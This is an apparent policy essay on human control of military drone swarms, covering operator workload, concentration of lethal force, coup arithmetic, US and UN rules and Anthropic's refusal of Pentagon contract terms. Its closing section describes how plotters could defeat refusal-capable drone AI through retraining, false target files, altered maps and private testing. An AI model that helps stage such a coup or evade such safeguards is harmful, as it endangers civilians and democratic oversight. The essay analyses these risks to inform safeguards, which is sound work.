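The makers' claim that an operator still makes every strike decision can be true even for a very large swarm, because his workload depends more on how many possible targets the drones find than on how many drones there are. Suppose 100 drones search a region and together find four possible targets an hour. If the operator spends ten minutes on each, he is busy for 40 minutes of the hour. He has time to examine the video, ask an analyst and, if he chooses, refuse the strike.

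Advance notice helps just as much. If 20 drones are going to attack 20 buildings next week, one person can spend half an hour reviewing each building, or ten hours in total, before the launch. Ukrainian long-range drones already use target files that people prepare in advance. But the operator can't learn that a building has filled with refugees since he approved it unless he still has a link to the drone.

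The claim fails when many targets appear at once and are moving. Suppose 20 drones find a convoy of 20 lorries and each drone picks out a different one. If the operator spends 45 seconds on each lorry, getting through all 20 takes 15 minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour, the last lorry has travelled ten kilometres by then. Adams says that off-the-shelf drones have batteries that last about 20 minutes, so some of the drones would probably have to turn back before the operator got to them.

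A commander could reasonably treat an enemy military convoy as one target and approve the attack with a single decision. If refugees' cars are mixed in with the lorries, someone has to look at each vehicle, and the attack needs more operators or fewer drones. Air defence is harder because 20 incoming drones may leave a few seconds in total to decide about all of them, and extra operators would not help much.

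Makers could support their claim by reporting how many targets each operator approves per hour at the busiest times, how long he spends on each, and what the drones do if he doesn't answer. The number of drones per operator isn't enough to show whether the claim is true, and neither is the statement that a human makes the final decision.

A long queue also makes an operator easier to deceive. Suppose the 19th of 20 targets is a civilian office falsely labeled as military. He may look up the address if he has ten minutes to review it, but if he is half an hour behind, he will probably just approve it.

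## Lethal force in the hands of few operators

When one person can direct 100 drones, an army's ability to kill may come to depend on very few people. Concentration is the share of a force's killing power that a given number of people control. High concentration helps someone who wants to seize power if he can choose the operators, but it hurts him if he has to rely on operators he can't replace.

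### How concentrated drone forces are

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told Reuters in June 2026 that the branch made up 2.5 percent of the armed forces and had caused about a third of Russian losses over the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). If so, the branch caused about 20 times as many Russian losses per member as the rest of the armed forces. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* reports that in one August the branch had 2.2 percent of the personnel and made more than 21,000 of 60,000 verified hits.

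These claims come from a branch that wants to double its share of the armed forces. They also count only kills, so they leave out the infantry holding the trenches while drone crews do the shooting, though the front would collapse without that infantry.

The branch's claimed casualties have risen quickly. ArmyInform (2026), the Ukrainian military's news agency, credited it with hitting more than 100,000 Russian personnel in its first year. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that it hit more than 50,000 in the following autumn alone, over 20,000 of them in November. Brovdi's target for each strike crew is ten confirmed casualties a month. If crews averaged that, about 2,000 of them would account for November's total, with perhaps 2,000 pilots at the controls.

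Those pilots do not control all of Ukraine's drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but many of the crews belong to ordinary brigades. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) puts Russian casualties from all Ukrainian attack drones at 302,000 by late October, or about 30,000 a month. At that pace, Brovdi's branch caused a little over half of the drone casualties in autumn. The news agency Ukrinform reported that in October the Ground Forces presented their own Drone Forces, which are spread through the army rather than forming a separate branch. Someone who won over all of Brovdi's crews would therefore still face thousands of armed drones controlled by others.

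Russia's elite drone organisation, Rubicon, grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 in 2026, according to FPRI. That was about 5 percent of the 101,000 drone troops that Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimated Russia had in April. Rubicon's share of Russian hits is harder to establish. Few of its people fly drones. Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* describes an enlarged unit of 474 people with 54 strike crews, so if each crew has one pilot at the controls at a time, about one person in nine is flying.

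The US Air Force's drone crews are a smaller group, numbering 2,239 in September 2019 by GAO's figures, well under 1 percent of the active-duty Air Force. Far fewer are at the controls at once. Sixty patrols, each with one aircraft on station, need 120 people, a pilot and a sensor operator for each aircraft. But Reaper drones provide only a small part of American firepower. Most still comes from crewed aircraft, ships and artillery, so the United States has not concentrated its lethal force in these few operators.

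### The Autonomous Warfare Command

An army can also concentrate the authority to give orders without reducing the number of operators. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from several services in one region or for one function.

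Under an internal Pentagon memo of November 30, the Autonomous Warfare Command would begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Officials plan to consult Congress by the end of December on giving the command the power to buy equipment and other powers that normally belong to a military service. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

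It is unclear how much lethal force the new commander would direct. The approved mission is mostly about working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons, which sounds more like supplying drones than firing them. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Officers in those components could hold up an illegal order if it had to pass through them, but not if the headquarters could send orders straight to the drones.

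Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy such systems from several providers. A single headquarters makes the first recommendation harder to follow, but not impossible. The Pentagon has a sound military reason to centralize, since separate services can waste years developing drones that don't work together.

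Russia has put part of its drone force in a reserve under President Putin. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the retired Polish colonel Ireneusz Kulesza, identifies eight drone brigades. Six belong to military districts or the airborne forces. The other two, the 50th "Varyag" Brigade and Grom Kaskad, are in the reserve Putin controls as Supreme Commander-in-Chief. The 50th is growing from 1,300 people to 7,000. Some of its battalions protect Russian border regions from Ukrainian drones, an ordinary defensive task that also puts drone crews from the president's reserve on Russian soil.

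### How many willing people a leader needs

Suppose a force has 1,000 armed vehicles and a leader needs 900 of them to seize power. With one operator per vehicle, he fails if more than 100 of the 1,000 operators refuse. If each operator can run 100 vehicles, he needs only nine willing operators.

Whether he can find those nine depends on how many operators the army has trained. If it has trained only ten, two refusals stop him, but if it has trained 1,000, he can pass over anyone he distrusts. The table gives his chance of getting 900 vehicles in each case, assuming that every operator decides independently.

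| Chance that each operator refuses | 1,000 operators, one vehicle each | Only ten operators, 100 vehicles each | Any nine of 1,000 operators, 100 vehicles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | Over 99% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 15% | Under 1% | 54% | Over 99% |
| 30% | Under 1% | 15% | Over 99% |
| 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 67% |

A leader with ten operators is harder to stop than one with 1,000 only when refusals are fairly common. A force of 1,000 will then stop him reliably, while a force of ten often won't. When refusals are rare, the large force almost never stops him, but the small one occasionally does because two of its ten members happen to refuse. He gains most when he needs few operators and can choose them from many, because even if 99 percent of 1,000 would refuse, about ten would not.

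A plotter still has to recruit his operators without anyone giving him away. If each person he approaches has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal exposes the plot, he has a 39 percent chance of recruiting nine people and practically no chance of recruiting 900. The secrecy of a small crew may therefore help him more than the number of vehicles each person controls.

Nine is also too low for any force that exists today. With the same ratio of support staff to vehicles as in the OFFSET trial, 900 vehicles would need about 67 people, most of them launching, repairing and monitoring the machines. The leader could lie to many of them about the mission's purpose. The operators would be too busy to judge each target, but that may not matter to a leader who mainly wants to terrify a capital.

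### Why refusals come together

The first row of the table uses the opt-out rate from Campo's interviews. The crews he interviewed were flying authorised wartime missions under commanders whose right to give orders they had little reason to doubt, so the rate is not a reliable guide to what operators would do in a coup. An operator who had no objection to those missions might still refuse to fire on a crowd in their own country.

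The true figure could be much higher than 3.6 percent. It could also be lower if the leader had chosen the crews himself, threatened their families or convinced them that the crowd was armed.

The assumption that operators decide independently is even less realistic. They receive the same order on the same day, watch the same news and know one another. Each may refuse only if others do, because a person who refuses alone faces prison, a punishment that is hard to impose on 500 people. Milgram's participants were also far more likely to stop after two fellow teachers had refused.

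Suppose that 15 percent would refuse on average, but the rate depends on whether operators have reason to doubt the leader's story. Eight times out of ten, the story stays credible and only 2 percent refuse. The other two times, it is discredited and 67 percent refuse. With 1,000 operators, he now succeeds 80 percent of the time, rather than almost never. With only ten, he succeeds about 79 percent of the time. The large force has lost its advantage because its members all respond to the same news.

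A thousand operators are a much better safeguard if they can learn independently what is happening. Crews spread across several bases, with working phones and different commanders, are harder to deceive all at once. But each crew also has more trouble seeing that others are refusing, so a crew that would have joined a mutiny may fire because it thinks it is alone.

Petrograd in 1917 shows how quickly soldiers can change sides. On a Sunday in February (old Russian calendar), men of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators. The next morning they mutinied, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt. The tsar abdicated within days. An estimate of the refusal rate based on Sunday's shooting would have been far too low by Monday night.

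### Choosing operators for loyalty

A ruler can screen 500 people far more thoroughly than 50,000. He can also pay the smaller group well, house them apart from everyone else and have somebody watch them.

Rubicon has several of these features. It pays well and could take the best crews from frontline units. According to Militarnyi, one of its commander's deputies handles political work and counterintelligence for the FSB, the Russian security service. These arrangements make sense in a war against Ukraine, where an elite unit needs skilled pilots and has to keep out spies. They would also be useful if Rubicon were used against Russians, but they don't show that anyone is preparing it for that.

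Selecting operators carefully becomes harder as a force grows. Rubicon has relaxed its recruitment standards to expand, and it now competes with the 50th Brigade for recruits. A ruler who wants a large drone force with carefully chosen operators may have to settle for fewer operators, each controlling more drones.

Good pay and careful selection may also make operators loyal to their commander rather than to the state. When Rubicon's first commander, Colonel Sergey Budnikov, lost his post and moved to the 50th Brigade, about 600 specialists went with him. They may have been following orders. But if they went by choice, a head of state would have reason to worry about him, and a plotter would have reason to approach him first.

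### The bargaining power of specialists

Operators have some power because they are scarce. If the pilots of the 54 strike crews in a Rubicon unit refused to fly, the other 420 people could still launch and repair drones but would struggle to hit anything. During its long shortage of drone crews, the US Air Force needed to keep the people it had, and an employer in that position has to listen to complaints.

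Concentrating the best people in one organisation also makes a force more fragile. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that Rubicon's structure created vulnerabilities that Ukraine exploits with precision strikes. A refusal by Rubicon's crews could do similar damage. Rubicon also draws pilots from ordinary brigades, which leaves fewer skilled crews elsewhere who could take over.

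The operators' power to refuse a strike lasts only while their skill is rare, so drones that a soldier can learn to fly in a day would remove most of that power.

### What happened when soldiers received such orders

Past confrontations between soldiers and crowds offer some evidence about whether loyalty or scarcity matters more.

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The leadership replaced him and later imprisoned him. Few people can command a group army, but China had other officers who could, and under them the 38th entered Beijing and took part in the killing that June.

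Bahrain is the clearest case of a government selecting its security forces for loyalty. Its Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population and had recruited those forces largely from Sunnis, including many foreigners. When mass protests began in 2011, the forces fired on demonstrators and very few defected. Troops from neighbouring monarchies also helped the government, so the loyalty of its own forces was not the only reason it survived.

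In the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, by contrast, the plotters wanted Alpha, an elite KGB unit, to lead an assault on the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused. The assault never took place, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Alpha had been carefully selected, and that January it had stormed the television tower in Vilnius, where more than a dozen civilians died. Its record of obedience did not predict what it would do in August. The plotters also faced other obstacles, as army commanders were wavering and tens of thousands of people had surrounded the building.

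These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and none involved drones, so they support only a tentative judgement. Loyalty and replacement seem to have countered refusal more effectively where a ruler was already in control and had months or years to prepare. Refusal by a few specialists seems to have mattered most in a hurried coup, when the plotters needed a particular unit that night and the rest of the army was undecided.

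On that reading, concentrating drones in few hands is most dangerous when a sitting head of state does it. He can choose the operators years in advance, train replacements and give orders through a lawful chain of command. Officers who seized a drone headquarters overnight would have to use whoever was on shift, and two or three refusals might stop them.

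## What law and policy require of the operator

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike. The rule that officials most often cite as a guarantee of human control, in Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify who must exercise that judgment, or when. A commander who decides on Monday to send autonomous drones into a valley has exercised judgment, even if nobody is watching when the drones kill people there on Tuesday.

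The US government reads the phrase this way too. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it explained that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A planner with a week may make those decisions better than an operator with 45 seconds. But in a coup the planners would be the plotters, so their own judgment would satisfy the rule.

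The directive also provides for people to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense policy. This is at most an opt-out veto, meant for malfunctions. It would not cover a drone that attacks a parliament on its commander's orders, because that drone is working as intended.

The directive waives the senior officials' review for supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they target equipment rather than people. The review approves a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon's last rewrite of the directive, in 2023, lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that the rewrite imposed no major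 new limits.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

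A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. An operator who had to approve each strike might catch the trick.

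The six questions concern friendly fire, civilian harm, enemy manipulation and what allies have been told, but not whether an operator will be able to decline a strike. A weapon could satisfy Gallego on all of them and still fire without anyone's approval.

The deadline for revising the directive was September 3. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed the directive at the centre of a Washington argument over whether the government has adequate guardrails for bombing with AI. No revised version appears to have been made public by early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the text. Tan argued in Just Security in July that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. That may be right, but better definitions would not give an operator any more power to refuse, because the directive permits weapons on both sides of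 the line they draw.

### The defence bills in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. Only Congress can turn the policy into law, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 10. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it means. The text also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

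| What the Senate committee would require | What it would give an operator |
|---|---|
| Systems that allow human supervision | A chance to watch |
| A way to intervene or terminate | A veto |
| Fail-safes that enable manual control | A power to approve strikes, but only after taking over |
| Adequate monitoring data | A better idea of what the weapon is doing |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Evidence after the strike |

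The monitoring data may be the most useful of these, since an operator can't object to what he doesn't know about. The records might help a court. But the strike goes ahead under every line of the table if the operator does nothing. The committee would require a human decision only for nuclear weapons. The bill bans using autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

The committee would also write the existing review process into law and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would give the department more discretion over how to do so.

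According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House voted down the terms for debating its defense policy bill on June 30, by 198 to 224. It passed the bill on July 22, by 216 to 212. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill in mid-July because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

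In September the Project On Government Oversight expected that negotiators from the two chambers might work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text, without a Senate vote. On October 22 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add robust safeguards. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. Congress has finished these bills an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1, so some delay is normal. The House's wording would let the Pentagon largely write its own rules, while the Senate's would give operators a legal right to a stop button but not to withhold consent.

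### The UN talks

The existing law of war puts its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must cancel it if they learn that the target is not military. But the law has never required every weapon to be recallable, and some, such as artillery shells, are not.

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia, which has long maintained that existing law is enough, also resisted binding rules.

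More than 120 countries have called for a treaty. Many of them favour something like the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban unpredictable ones, and limit the rest by target, place and duration. The ban on targeting people comes closest of the rules under discussion to requiring an operator who can decline, because a person would have to choose each human target. American diplomats have generally preferred "human judgment" to "human control", and a treaty that used their phrase could allow nearly everything the directive allows.

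Two features of the forum limit what operators can expect from it. It works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding text, although treaty supporters could negotiate one elsewhere without them. The governments also met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflicts but not riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the drafters widen that scope, a government that sent autonomous drones against demonstrators might not break the new rules.

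### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also refuse certain uses of its technology. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including labelling it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of that labelling.

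A supplier has much more time than a drone pilot to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic could take weeks and consult its own lawyers. Because it was judging a contract, however, it could refuse a category of use but not a particular strike. Claude was still in use in Maven when the war with Iran began on February 28, and Anthropic's two exceptions did not forbid software that helps people find targets.

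The company was also easy to punish and, at least in part, to replace. An army can avoid needing a supplier's agreement to each new use by running a model whose weights anyone can download. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies".

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a supplier that changes its mind during a war could leave soldiers without a tool they depend on, much as happened with Ukraine's naval drones after Musk's decision about Starlink. But "any lawful use" is a weak standard because the buyer's own lawyers decide what is lawful.

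Anthropic's refusal had an effect outside the contract. The dispute drew attention to the administration's changes to AI policy, and Liang links a series of Senate bills on military AI to unease about those changes. A drone pilot who refuses in a classified briefing room seldom gets that much attention.

### Requiring approval for strikes on people

A law could require opt-in firing for any strike likely to kill someone. It could exempt weapons that shoot at missiles and uncrewed aircraft, where the case for speed is strongest. It could also permit terminal guidance, as long as a person had marked the target before the link failed.

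The rule would still lead to deaths in some battles. Defenders in a trench might be overrun while an operator worked through his approvals, and an army facing wide-area jamming would have to let some moving targets go. These drawbacks are serious for Ukraine but negligible for a force that follows suspects for days before firing.

Much would depend on how the law is worded. Software trained to recognise lorries is arguably aimed at equipment, but every lorry on the road has a driver. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was searching for propane tanks. The law would therefore have to cover weapons that target vehicles and buildings likely to have people in them, as well as weapons designed to recognise a human body.

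Enforcement is harder, because on many drones the requirement for operator approval is only a software setting. A partial remedy could be the kind of electronic lock that the United States has fitted to many of its nuclear weapons since the 1960s, which opens only with a code. With a similar lock on a drone's warhead, plotters would have to alter the hardware rather than change a setting. However, the nuclear codes come from the top, so they guard against a rogue crew but not a rogue president. To protect the operator's power to refuse, the operator's station would have to hold the code, with no copy at headquarters.

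### Approval by more than one person

American nuclear missile crews also work in pairs. Two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second control centre must do the same before a missile launches. The same arrangement for drones would need few extra people, because approving a target takes little labour.

The voting rule matters more than the number of people. An army worried that one nervous officer would block a lawful strike might require approval from any two of three.

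| Chance that each person refuses | One operator blocks the strike | Both of two must approve | Any two of three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 15% | 28% | 6% |
| 67% | 67% | 89% | 75% |

If refusals are uncommon, a two-of-three rule stops fewer strikes than a single operator would, because stopping a strike takes two refusals. It stops more only when more than half of the people would refuse.

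The table's figures again depend on people deciding independently, but two officers who watch the same screen and answer to the same colonel may be little better as a check than one. A second approver would add more if he belonged to a different command and could check the target against sources the first command does not run. Commanders would complain about the delay, with good reason when a target is about to disappear.

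### Recording and protecting refusals

Rynearson's commanders first dealt with his refusal by leaving him off the schedule. A rule could make that harder by requiring the control station to log every refusal, with the reason, and send a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command. The commander could still look for someone willing, but any replacement crew would see that another crew had declined and why.

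The incident repository in the Senate committee's bill would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so it would not cover an operator's refusal to strike.

With a log, an operator could no longer refuse quietly. Someone who now avoids killing without telling his leaders might fire if refusing left a permanent record, so a log would need to come with legal protection. The law could protect anyone who honestly and reasonably believed that an order was unlawful, even if a court later disagreed. In February, POGO asked Congress to clarify how the military handles allegedly unlawful orders, as one of eight recommendations for the defence bill. Soldiers might claim legal doubt when their real reason was fear or politics, but limiting the protection to strikes where no friendly troops are in danger would reduce that risk.

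The law does little to protect operators who refuse orders if a coup succeeds and the plotters control the courts. Legal protection would help mostly before a coup, by getting crews and commanders used to refusals that lead to an inquiry without ruining the operator's career.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Software on the drone could also refuse a strike. Some legal scholars call this law-following AI, and Forethought wants it in military systems. It has advantages over an operator. It is still aboard when jamming cuts the link, it can examine all 100 targets on a list, and nobody can threaten it with prison.

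But several groups would control whether the software refuses. The developer trains the model. The armed force writes its instructions and may hold a copy that it can retrain; researchers have repeatedly removed the safeguards from models with downloadable weights at little cost. Government lawyers influence which reading of the law the model applies, and whoever runs the databases determines what information it has about a target. Any of these groups could make the software fire when its designers meant it to refuse.

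The killing of al-Awlaki shows how much depends on the lawyers. If a drone's software had treated the Justice Department's secret memo as binding, it would have fired where Rynearson refused. If it had relied on its own reading of the Constitution, the company that built it would have overruled the attorney general through its training methods. Developers could avoid much of this problem by limiting refusals to flagrant cases, such as an attack on a legislature or on people in the water. But the software would still have to recognise the legislature, and someone plotting the attack could change the software's map.

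A thousand drones with the same software would also make the same decision. If the software refuses the plotter's order, he loses every drone at once, which is better than most human forces could promise. But a single false file or legal argument that gets past it would give him the whole fleet. He can privately test as many as he likes on a copy of the software, whereas every pilot he approaches might report him. A foreign enemy could run similar tests, and might learn that painting red crosses on its lorries makes every drone refuse to strike.

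A government could divide control of the software, for instance by building drones that accept an update only if both the defence ministry and an independent inspectorate have signed it. It could also require both the operator and the software to approve a strike, so that either could stop it. Plotters would then have to get past both the operator and the software. If the army instead cited the software as a reason to remove the operator, plotters would have to get past only the software, which they could practise doing in private.
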